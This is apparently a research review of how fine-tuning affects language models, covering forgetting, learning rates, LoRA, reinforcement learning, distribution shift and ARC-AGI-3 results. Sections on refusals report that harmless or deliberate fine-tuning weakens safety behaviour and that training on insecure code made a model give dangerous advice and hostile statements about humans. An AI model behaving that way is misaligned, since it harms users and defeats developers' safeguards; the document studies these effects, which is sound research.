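A few random directions are a tiny sample of a space with billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B's refusals. They drew many random directions, counted how many left the score exactly at its best, and used the count to calculate, at 99% confidence, the minimum share of all directions that would do the same. For example, if all 100 directions tested had passed, the true share would be at least about 95%. This test gave the figure of more than 90% mentioned earlier, and more than 65% at twice that noise level.

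However, the paper reports its noise levels inconsistently. It gives the first level as 0.01, but in its raw data the safety score stays constant only up to 0.001. The test is therefore better evidence that a basin exists than of how wide it is.

### Does a wide basin protect a model?

Chen and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning should preserve old abilities as long as it stays inside the basin. They support this with a theorem about a model whose parameters carry random noise of spread σ. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by a distance D, the average score of the noisy model falls by at most

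D / (√(2π) σ).

For σ = 0.003, the value used for Qwen2.5-7B, the bound is about 133 × D, so a move of 0.0075 is enough for the bound to allow a fall from a perfect score to zero. Fine-tuning the model on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, moved it by 0.25 at a low learning rate and 3.14 at a higher one, both too far for the guarantee to cover.

By contrast, the basin for random noise has a radius of about 251 on the same scale. The larger Alpaca move is just over 1% of that, yet the safety score declined at a shorter distance along the Alpaca direction than along random ones. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore moves a model far beyond the region where the theorem guarantees safety, but not nearly as far as random noise can move it without harm, and neither figure predicts how much damage fine-tuning will do.

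Chen and colleagues found better evidence that basins matter by widening one. They pretrained two copies of a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model, adding random noise to one copy's parameters at every step to widen its basin, and then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. The loss on web text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 in the ordinary copy and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the noise-trained copy, so the wider basin reduced forgetting by about a quarter. In a shorter version of the experiment, a noise-trained copy learned the new material at nearly the same rate as an ordinary one. These results come from a single small model, but they suggest that stability can improve without an equal loss of plasticity.

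### Is the edge a cliff?

As noted earlier, the steep edges appear with pass/fail scoring, while measures based on probabilities change smoothly.

Arithmetic alone can produce such a difference. Suppose a program is 200 tokens long and a single wrong token ruins it. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.999, the whole program works 82% of the time, because 0.999²⁰⁰ is about 0.82. At 0.99 per token, the program works 13% of the time, and at 0.98 only 2%. Over the same range, the loss per token rises only from 0.001 to 0.02. Real coding tasks tolerate more variation, since many programs solve the same problem, but a gradual decline in per-token probability can still produce a sharp drop in the score.

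Chen and colleagues reply that the basin is more than an effect of thresholds. They made nine copies of Qwen2.5-7B, added random noise to each, and gave them all the same harmful request. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so only the noise could change its answer. All nine refused, but in different words, and one offered cybersecurity advice instead of the help requested. If the basin were just a region in which the most probable tokens stay the same, the wording would not have changed.

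This answers the narrow objection, although it rests on one request. It does not explain the edge of the basin, because all nine copies were inside it. A user is affected when a model stops writing working programs, whatever the cause, but the model's loss may rise gradually rather than jump. If so, a developer who tracks the probability of correct answers could see damage building up before the pass/fail score changes.

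### Small and large learning rates

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to reduce forgetting. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two specialist datasets. MedCalc has about 10,000 training examples of medical calculations based on patient notes, and ESCI has 49,000 shopping queries paired with products to classify. The researchers measured general ability by averaging scores on tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding.

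Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.000001 usually preserved much more general ability than higher rates did, with about the same performance on the new task. Many of the studies that had reported severe forgetting used rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002. In some cases, the low rate led to noticeably worse performance on the new task than higher rates did, or still reduced general ability somewhat.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured how much old ability a developer gives up for the last few points on a new task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for two passes through the data and tested nine kinds of earlier ability. In one comparison, they trained the model to use software tools at two settings. The version trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches (the groups of examples that the optimiser averages over in each step) scored 1.03 percentage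 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the earlier abilities.

They found a similar trade-off on chemistry questions. Choosing the settings by the chemistry score alone, rather than by the sum of gain and retention, raised the chemistry score by 2.2 points but lowered earlier ability by another 7.1 points. A third pass at a low rate did not fully make up the difference on the new tasks. The main findings also held for a model with 14 billion parameters.

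Lin and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the effect of the learning rate. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new data, they prove under certain assumptions that the harm to the old data is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the size of each step's change to the model's predictions, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Take Δ = 1, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 1. The limit is 0.6 when λ is 0.5 and 0.2 when λ is 0.1. It never falls below 0.1, however small the steps, so a low learning rate cannot guarantee zero forgetting.

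The theory also predicts that training data with many tokens to which the model assigns low probability needs smaller steps. For a given tolerance of forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of such tokens per example, so quadrupling s halves the safe step. This fits one of the ESCI results, in which a learning rate of 0.000005 worked about as well as 0.000001 when the training answers contained only the final label and no written reasoning.

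Low learning rates work less well when the new material is very unfamiliar, such as new facts or languages with little training data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that lowering the rate in such cases reduced forgetting but made the model worse at the new task. Its method instead adjusts the rate at every step. The harm from one step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss, so the method divides the rate by that square root. The rate at a loss of 4 is therefore half the rate at a loss of 1. Learning is slowest at the start, when the material is least familiar, and speeds up as the loss falls.

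Developers who choose settings only by the new-task score will often miss this kind of damage. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the parameters had moved distinguished harmful training runs from harmless ones. But developers may not need to run all nine tests of old abilities. Three of them, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same settings as the full set on both tasks used to check this.

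### Does LoRA forget less?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Instead of changing a weight matrix W directly, the developer adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training so few weights might make the model forget less.

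*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that even the small corrections made by LoRA can cause substantial forgetting, including losses of knowledge, reasoning and safety behaviour in Llama 2 7B chat. Forgetting grew with the number of parameters trained and the number of steps, and rose linearly with performance on the new task. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters could avoid forgetting.

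Lin and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on MedCalc at the same learning rate, 0.000001:

| Model | Full: new task | Full: general | LoRA: new task | LoRA: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

LoRA did worse in every column, but these results don't establish that it is the worse method. LoRA generally needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and its low scores on the new task suggest that it had barely begun to learn. The Gemma result differs so much from the other two that it may reflect a fault in that run. A fair comparison would tune each method separately and then compare how much general ability each keeps at the same new-task score. The evidence so far shows that LoRA does not prevent forgetting, but not how much LoRA reduces it.

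### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generated itself. Some researchers believe this approach, called on-policy training, is the key to learning without forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use as new tasks. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved on the new task, its benchmark scores stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

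Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions and that reinforcement learning finds one close to the model's existing behaviour. Suppose a model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.5, an equally correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the others raises A to 0.83 and B to 0.17. Imitating examples that always use B moves all the probability to B. Both models are always right, but the one trained on B has changed much more.

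The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures such changes. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.5 in the first case and ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct solution that diverges least from the old distribution.

To test whether KL divergence predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small network that they could train to completion. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. The new task was to name any even digit when shown an even digit and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so it had many equally good solutions. A curve based on KL divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Measures of how far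 the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When the small network imitated correct answers constructed to be as close as possible to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the source of the answers mattered more than whether the model also learned from wrong answers. A language model that learned only from its own correct answers retained about as much as one that also learned from its own wrong ones. A model trained on other models' answers, both right and wrong, forgot about as much as one trained by ordinary imitation.

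Joshi and colleagues dispute the claim that on-policy training is necessary. They compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a model writes its own answers and a copy that can see the example answer guides it token by token. They tuned both methods for the sum of gain and retention:

| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Loss of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
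| Chemistry | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar examination | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar examination | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning was competitive with the on-policy method on chemistry and tool use. On the bar examination, a set of multiple-choice legal questions, the on-policy method learned more and forgot less. When Joshi and colleagues allowed at most 3 points of forgetting, the on-policy method gained 18.5 points, compared with 7.3 for supervised fine-tuning. It also kept old abilities over a wider range of learning rates, so a developer who can try only a few learning rates has reason to prefer it.

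SDFT is not reinforcement learning, so this table does not directly test the result of Shenfeld and colleagues. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, gentler supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. The two results may differ because Shenfeld and colleagues used a smaller model or did not test the gentlest settings.

Their explanation could still be correct even if the advantage of reinforcement learning turns out to be smaller, because a low learning rate may be another way to keep the KL divergence small. A good test would be to measure the divergence in pairs of runs with similar gains but different amounts of forgetting, like those of Joshi and colleagues.

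### Has the model really forgotten?

A fine-tuned model that scores low on a test of an ability may still have the ability but have stopped using it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) writes the solution to a fine-tuning task as g(f(x)), where f is an ability from pretraining and g turns its result into the required output. If fine-tuning has changed only g, f is still there, and a little retraining should recover it.

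The best direct evidence for such recovery is the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, in which retraining only the output layer restored most of the lost performance in small language models. Joshi and colleagues' results in larger models also suggest that the knowledge remained. Most of the decline was in tasks where the model must write something, such as code, worked mathematics or a refusal, while scores on fixed-choice tests stayed comparatively stable. A model that had lost its knowledge should have done badly on both kinds of task.

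However, these tests covered different subjects, and long answers are more fragile than short ones, as the 200-token program showed. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both written and multiple-choice form.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics at a low learning rate reduced its average general score from 66.89 to 64.15. With part of the network frozen, the score fell only to 66.11, and the model learned the mathematics about as well. Fine-tuning on code raised general scores, in one case from 68.89 to 71.47, so specialisation does not always reduce general ability. The freezing result shows that developers can prevent some of the decline, but not whether a lost ability can be recovered.

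A recovery experiment needs a control, because retraining can also teach an ability from scratch. Suppose a fine-tuned model can no longer solve a certain kind of puzzle, but regains 95% of its old score after retraining on 100 examples. If a similar model that never had the ability needs 10,000 examples to reach the same score, most of the ability probably survived fine-tuning. If it also needs only 100, the quick recovery is little evidence that the ability survived.

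Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping the original model and giving it the fine-tuned model's answer as part of its prompt. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this method. Across 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models, the original stayed within 2.2 percentage points of its usual scores on tests of general ability, on average. It also came within about 2 points of the fine-tuned model on tests of competition mathematics and coding. The method requires running two models for every question.

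### Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but ordinary fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which one pass over the Alpaca dataset raised a chat model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning meant to remove a model's safeguards can do so quickly while leaving its other abilities intact.

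The training examples may be part of the cause. In most instruction datasets, every request gets a helpful answer, so fine-tuning trains the model to comply and hardly ever to refuse.

Refusals may also weaken as part of the general decline in written answers. Joshi and colleagues included two safety tests among their nine measures, and high learning rates lowered scores on these as well as on code and mathematics. Changes in most of the nine measures were strongly correlated across training settings. If this explanation is right, settings that preserve coding should also preserve many refusals. Developers should still test refusals separately, because a good average can hide a large loss in one category.

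### A pull back towards pretraining

Alignment is the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues argue that the refusals learned in this training are fragile because a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a stretched spring.

Their theory treats a language model as a text compressor. A token that the model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. The theory predicts that when further training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset changes by an amount inversely related to the dataset's size. On the simplest reading, if the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment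 data changes 1,000 times as much.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises experiments in which training an aligned model back towards its earlier behaviour consistently produced a lower training loss than aligning it in the first place. Models with more alignment training also reverted faster. Both results suggest that alignment training hid the pretrained behaviour without erasing it.

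The faster return is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any process that pulls both models towards the same endpoint at the same relative speed would produce it, whatever the sizes of the datasets. For example, if one model has a safety score of 0.9 and another has 0.6, and further training takes each of them halfway to 0.3, the first falls by 0.3 and the second by 0.15. A stronger test would hold the starting score constant and vary only the amount of pretraining or alignment data.

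Ji and colleagues also report that elasticity grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. According to the summary, larger models lost performance faster at first and then more slowly. This conflicts with the prediction of Chen and colleagues that larger models, with their wider basins, should be more robust to fine-tuning. However, the basin widths were measured with random noise, while the reversion was measured under further training. A model could be very robust to noise and still revert easily to its pretrained behaviour when trained further. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory depends on an assumption about how probability is spread over possible responses, and that cost prevented them from testing it throughout pretraining and alignment.

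### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause bad behaviour far outside the fine-tuned task, which is called emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues describe the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned a chat model on programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave dangerous advice and made hostile statements about humans in reply to unrelated questions. A control model trained on the same requests with secure code did not show this behaviour.

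The control rules out fine-tuning on code as the cause, so the difference must lie in the insecure answers. Catastrophic forgetting is also a poor description of the result, since the model did more than lose its refusals.

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the loss surface. They moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights in the directions that training on the insecure code and on the secure code would move them. The model's general knowledge held up equally well in both directions, but its refusals broke down after a much shorter move in the insecure-code direction. This shows how a model can stay capable while it becomes unsafe. It does not explain the hostile statements, because the safety test measured only whether the model refused harmful requests.

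Emergent misalignment seems to depend partly on tendencies the model already had, but it does not seem to be a simple return to pretraining. If elasticity alone explained it, the fine-tuned model should behave like the pretrained model it came from. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the two and found that their alignment scores usually differed in both mean and spread, although there were signs of a positive correlation. The internal activity that each test question produced before the narrow fine-tuning also helped to predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards.

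The narrow training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on training questions and on unrelated test questions. This may be how training on code affects the model's answers on other subjects, but the similarity alone does not prove it.

Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules for one narrow dataset, looking for a version of the model that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Gentle training can prevent much ordinary forgetting because many different changes to a model will teach it the new task. With this dataset, it may be harder to teach the task without making the model broadly misaligned.

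## How do models fare in domains they were not trained on?

Many models do badly in unfamiliar domains at first, but they may still learn them quickly. In one controlled study, language models solved almost no problems of a new type, then learned to solve them from a tiny amount of new training data. Frontier systems have gone from near-total failure to high scores on games designed to be unfamiliar, but those scores come from a succession of different models and depend heavily on the software around each one.

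### Unchanged, prompted or retrained

A developer who takes a model into a new domain has three options:

- Use the model unchanged. Its answer to an input x is f(x; θ), where θ stands for the parameters as earlier training left them.
- Put worked examples from the new domain in the prompt, so that the answer becomes f(examples, x; θ). The extra text can change the answer, but θ stays the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.
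- Train the model briefly on the new domain, which replaces θ with new parameters θ\*, and then use f(x; θ\*).

Suppose a model finds the liability clause in 40% of Portuguese shipping contracts. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it finds the clause in 65%, but its score returns to 40% if the developer deletes the examples. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, it finds the clause in 80% with no examples in the prompt.

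Only the rise from 40% to 80% tests the plasticity of the parameters, because only that gain comes from further training. The 40% figure measures how much of the new domain the model's earlier training already covers. The 65% figure shows that the model can pick up a pattern from its input, a skill it acquired in earlier training. A model could do well on both and still be hard to train further.

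The first two cases matter because people use a whole system, made up of the parameters, the prompt, any stored notes and the surrounding software, and this system can adapt while its parameters stay frozen. Under the definition by Abel and colleagues, this would be plasticity. Some puzzle-solving programs train on each puzzle's examples before they answer, so they belong to the third case, even if the user never notices the training.

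### Does accuracy on familiar data carry over?

Much of the early evidence on the first case comes from image classifiers. Researchers train a classifier on one collection of images and test it on another that differs systematically, such as satellite photographs of a different continent. They call the difference a distribution shift.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that classifiers' accuracy on shifted data was strongly correlated with their accuracy on familiar data. The pattern held across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training, and for subjects as different as satellite images and wildlife photographs. The ranking of classifiers on familiar data therefore usually predicts their ranking on shifted data, even though they can all lose accuracy when the domain changes. For example, one classifier might drop from 90% to 75% and a better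 one from 95% to 82%.

The correlation was weaker in some cases, including certain artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and a set of tissue slides. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that it can reverse when the training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many irrelevant details. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training X-rays carry the wrong diagnosis. A network that fits all 1,000 labels must use something other than the disease to fit those 50, perhaps the position of a marker on the film. This may do little harm on other X-rays from the same hospital, but at a hospital that places its markers differently, the network that fitted its training data most closely could make the most mistakes.

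### How fine-tuning can distort features

The way a developer adapts a pretrained network can also break the pattern. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared three methods: full fine-tuning, which changes every layer; training only the last layer; and training the last layer first, then all the layers together. The table gives the average accuracy on six familiar datasets and ten shifted ones.

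| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher on familiar data than training the last layer alone, but about 7 points lower on shifted data. The drop was largest for networks trained to classify sketches of objects and then tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. These networks scored 55.5% with full fine-tuning and 79.7% with only the last layer trained.

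Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a small linear network. An invented version of their two-dimensional example shows the steps. The network computes

output = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained features and v is the last layer. The correct output is 15x₁ + 15x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 4, so the features are already right apart from their scale, and v starts at zero. Every fine-tuning example has x₂ = 0.

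Training only the last layer raises v to 3.75. The network then computes 15x₁ + 15x₂, which is correct everywhere, although it never trained on an input with a nonzero x₂.

Full fine-tuning also changes b₁, but it cannot change b₂, because the gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always zero in the training data. Gradient descent with very small steps raises v² and b₁² by equal amounts, so b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 16. Training stops when v · b₁ reaches 15, which happens at v = 3 and b₁ = 5. The network now computes 15x₁ + 12x₂. It is right on all the familiar data and 20% too low on inputs that vary only in x₂. Fine-tuning has scaled up one feature but not the other, which is what Kumar and colleagues mean by distortion.

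Stopping early would not help. The output for x₂ is 4v, and v rises from 0 to 3, so the output is closest to 15 at the end of training. Training the last layer first solves the problem. If full fine-tuning then starts from v = 3.75, the error on the training data is already zero, so the weights do not change.

In real networks, Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point for full fine-tuning by accuracy on the shifted data, which developers can rarely do. Average accuracy on that data still rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% when they trained the last layer alone. Full fine-tuning also moved the features of individual animal photographs by a distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. These distances were about a twentieth as large when they trained the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network.

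The second measurement supports the remedy better than it supports the mechanism. In the linear example, the features of the shifted inputs do not move at all, but in the real network they moved almost 90% as far as those of the other inputs. The theory also assumes good pretrained features and a large shift. Full fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer when the new images closely resembled the old ones, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were poorer.

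A "shifted" domain here is one absent from the fine-tuning data. Kumar and colleagues assume that pretraining produced features useful in both domains, for instance because it included unlabelled images from each. Their result is therefore about how a model can lose breadth it already had, much as fine-tuned language models can lose general abilities. Language models usually keep their pretrained output layer during fine-tuning, so an untrained last layer should cause them less trouble, but Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

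### Averaging with the original model

Another remedy works after fine-tuning has finished. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman and colleagues, 2021) starts with a zero-shot model, an image classifier that can sort pictures into categories without any training on the task. The method fine-tunes a copy and then averages the two sets of parameters:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ is the original model, θ₁ the fine-tuned one, and α a number between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.2 in the original and 0.6 after fine-tuning, it becomes 0.4 at α = 0.5. The result is one ordinary model, which costs no more to run than either of the two.

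The original model did better than its fine-tuned copy on shifted data but worse on familiar data. Averaging their weights produced a model that did better than the fine-tuned copy on shifted data and kept high accuracy on familiar data. This works only if no loss barrier separates the two models. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high along the whole straight line between them, as others had found for networks that share part of their training. Averaging is a way to look along that line for a point that lies in both G-old and G-new.

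*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same formula to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. Averaging a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning with earlier weights increased the share of competition mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning also reached higher single-attempt accuracy, with less data, when it started from the averaged model rather than from an early or late checkpoint.

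The second result is directly relevant to plasticity because the averaged parameters were a better starting point for further training. It agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that moving a heavily fine-tuned model halfway back towards its base improved later reinforcement learning. Both experiments stayed within mathematics, so neither moved the model to a new domain.

### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

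Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. If the steps reflect a general method, they should also help with new kinds of problems. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using models whose training data they controlled completely.

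The problems apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then into CCYRN. The model must write both the intermediate and final strings. Zhao and colleagues trained models on some combinations of operations and tested them on others. Edit distance measures how far the model's text is from the correct text, with 0 for a perfect match.

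| Test problems | Entirely correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations seen in training | 100% | 0 |
| New combinations of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only new operations | 0% | 0.30 |

The models' written reasoning did not explain their answers in two cases. In the second row, the models had practised each operation and three of the four possible pairs, but not moving the first letter to the end twice. When tested on that pair, they wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but nearly always got the final one wrong. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on one order of the two operations and tested it on the reverse order, it got every intermediate string wrong but every answer right. The order makes no difference to the final string, so the model could reach the right answer by following the steps it had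 memorised.

Other changes reduced performance similarly. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Inserting a stray symbol into the question also made them perform worse.

Pass/fail scoring makes these failures look more complete than they were. The edit distance of 0.13 in the second row means most of the text was right, although the models had still not learned to apply a familiar operation twice.

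Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem that ties performance to the difference Δ between the training and test data, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. With B = 1 and a difference of 0.1, the shift can add at most 0.2 to the loss. At a difference of 0.5 or more, the bound allows the worst possible loss and so rules nothing out. The theorem therefore permits failure in a distant domain without predicting it. A model that had learned the general rule could score perfectly there and still satisfy the bound.

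These failures all occurred in the first case, where the model is given new problems with its parameters unchanged. In the third case, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on data that included unseen combinations, and a share of about 0.015% was enough for it to learn them quickly. If the full set contained every possible four-letter string, that would be about 69 examples. The network was brittle outside its training distribution but also highly plastic, and testing only the unchanged model would have missed this plasticity.

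Most of these models are small and were trained from scratch on nothing but letter puzzles, so the results may not apply to large pretrained models. A network trained on only two operations is unlikely to learn what an operation is in general, whereas a large model's pretraining data includes many ciphers and programs that implement them. Zhao and colleagues partly address this concern. Their results were similar for models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, showed the same trends after fine-tuning on the puzzles.

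But the fine-tuning may have narrowed the pretrained models, as it did in many of the experiments on forgetting. Describing the operations in plain words to a model with no puzzle training would be a fairer test of breadth. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that letter puzzles lack the richness of natural language, and that nobody can calculate Δ for a commercial model whose training data is secret. Their study shows that fluent reasoning steps can come from narrow pattern-matching, but it does not establish that this happens in frontier models.

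### Games with no instructions

Frontier models' training data covers most public material, so testers have to invent new tasks for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a benchmark of small video games that come without instructions. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with the number that people needed on their first attempt. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than this human baseline, and less if it completes them all but needs more actions.

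These games fall under the second case. The model learns about each game from the input it receives while playing, and its parameters do not change.

Software called a harness passes the screen to the model and carries out the model's actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps, and it allows a like-for-like comparison of different companies' models. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The table shows results on ARC Prize's unpublished games.

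| Results from | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, as rescored | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The July and September tests may not match exactly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness in July discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and the article mentions no notes. Even so, a change of harness probably does not explain most of a rise from 0.5% to 81%.

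### Why rising scores do not show that a model adapted

Each row of the table describes a different model. Developers changed the training data, the training methods and often the size of the network from one model to the next. The scores show that developers got better at producing models that can play these games. To show that a single model adapted, an experimenter would have to test it before and after exposing it to something new.

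The games may also be more familiar to a later model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones, though nobody outside the company has shown that it did. ARC Prize attributes the higher score to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently.

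Results on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, give some reason for doubt. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it could not have learned them by playing. This is a mild form of contamination, in which a new game belongs to a familiar genre. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.

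The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points more with the provider adapter than with the standard harness, even though its parameters were the same and its reasoning setting was lower. In an earlier example, which OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% when the software kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old context. The Decoder compares this with the official score of 7.8%, which would make it almost a fivefold increase. That comparison probably mixes two sets of games, because the "tripled" in OpenAI's title fits better with the 13.33% that Sol had scored on the public games.

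Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report scores of about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the models' parameters. ARC Prize has not verified these scores. When a game went badly, the team replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the scores somewhat.

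These gains are adaptation by the system. A model that remembers its reasoning between moves can build on it instead of working out the same things again. But some harnesses contain their designers' knowledge of particular games. The Decoder reports a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In that test, the harness's designers had done the adapting, and it did not carry over to the unfamiliar game.

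Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. This is a large improvement in what a model can do without further training, but it came with a new model, which may still have had a good deal of related training.

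Two further experiments could separate these explanations. One could test adaptation within a game by erasing a model's memory between levels and comparing its efficiency with that of an identical copy that keeps its memory. If the two do equally well on later levels, the model had probably learned the rules before the game or inferred them again on each level. One could test the plasticity of the parameters by fine-tuning a fixed checkpoint on a few games of a new type, with a fixed budget, and then measuring both its score on other games of that type and its earlier abilities. Neither kind of test produced the scores in the table.

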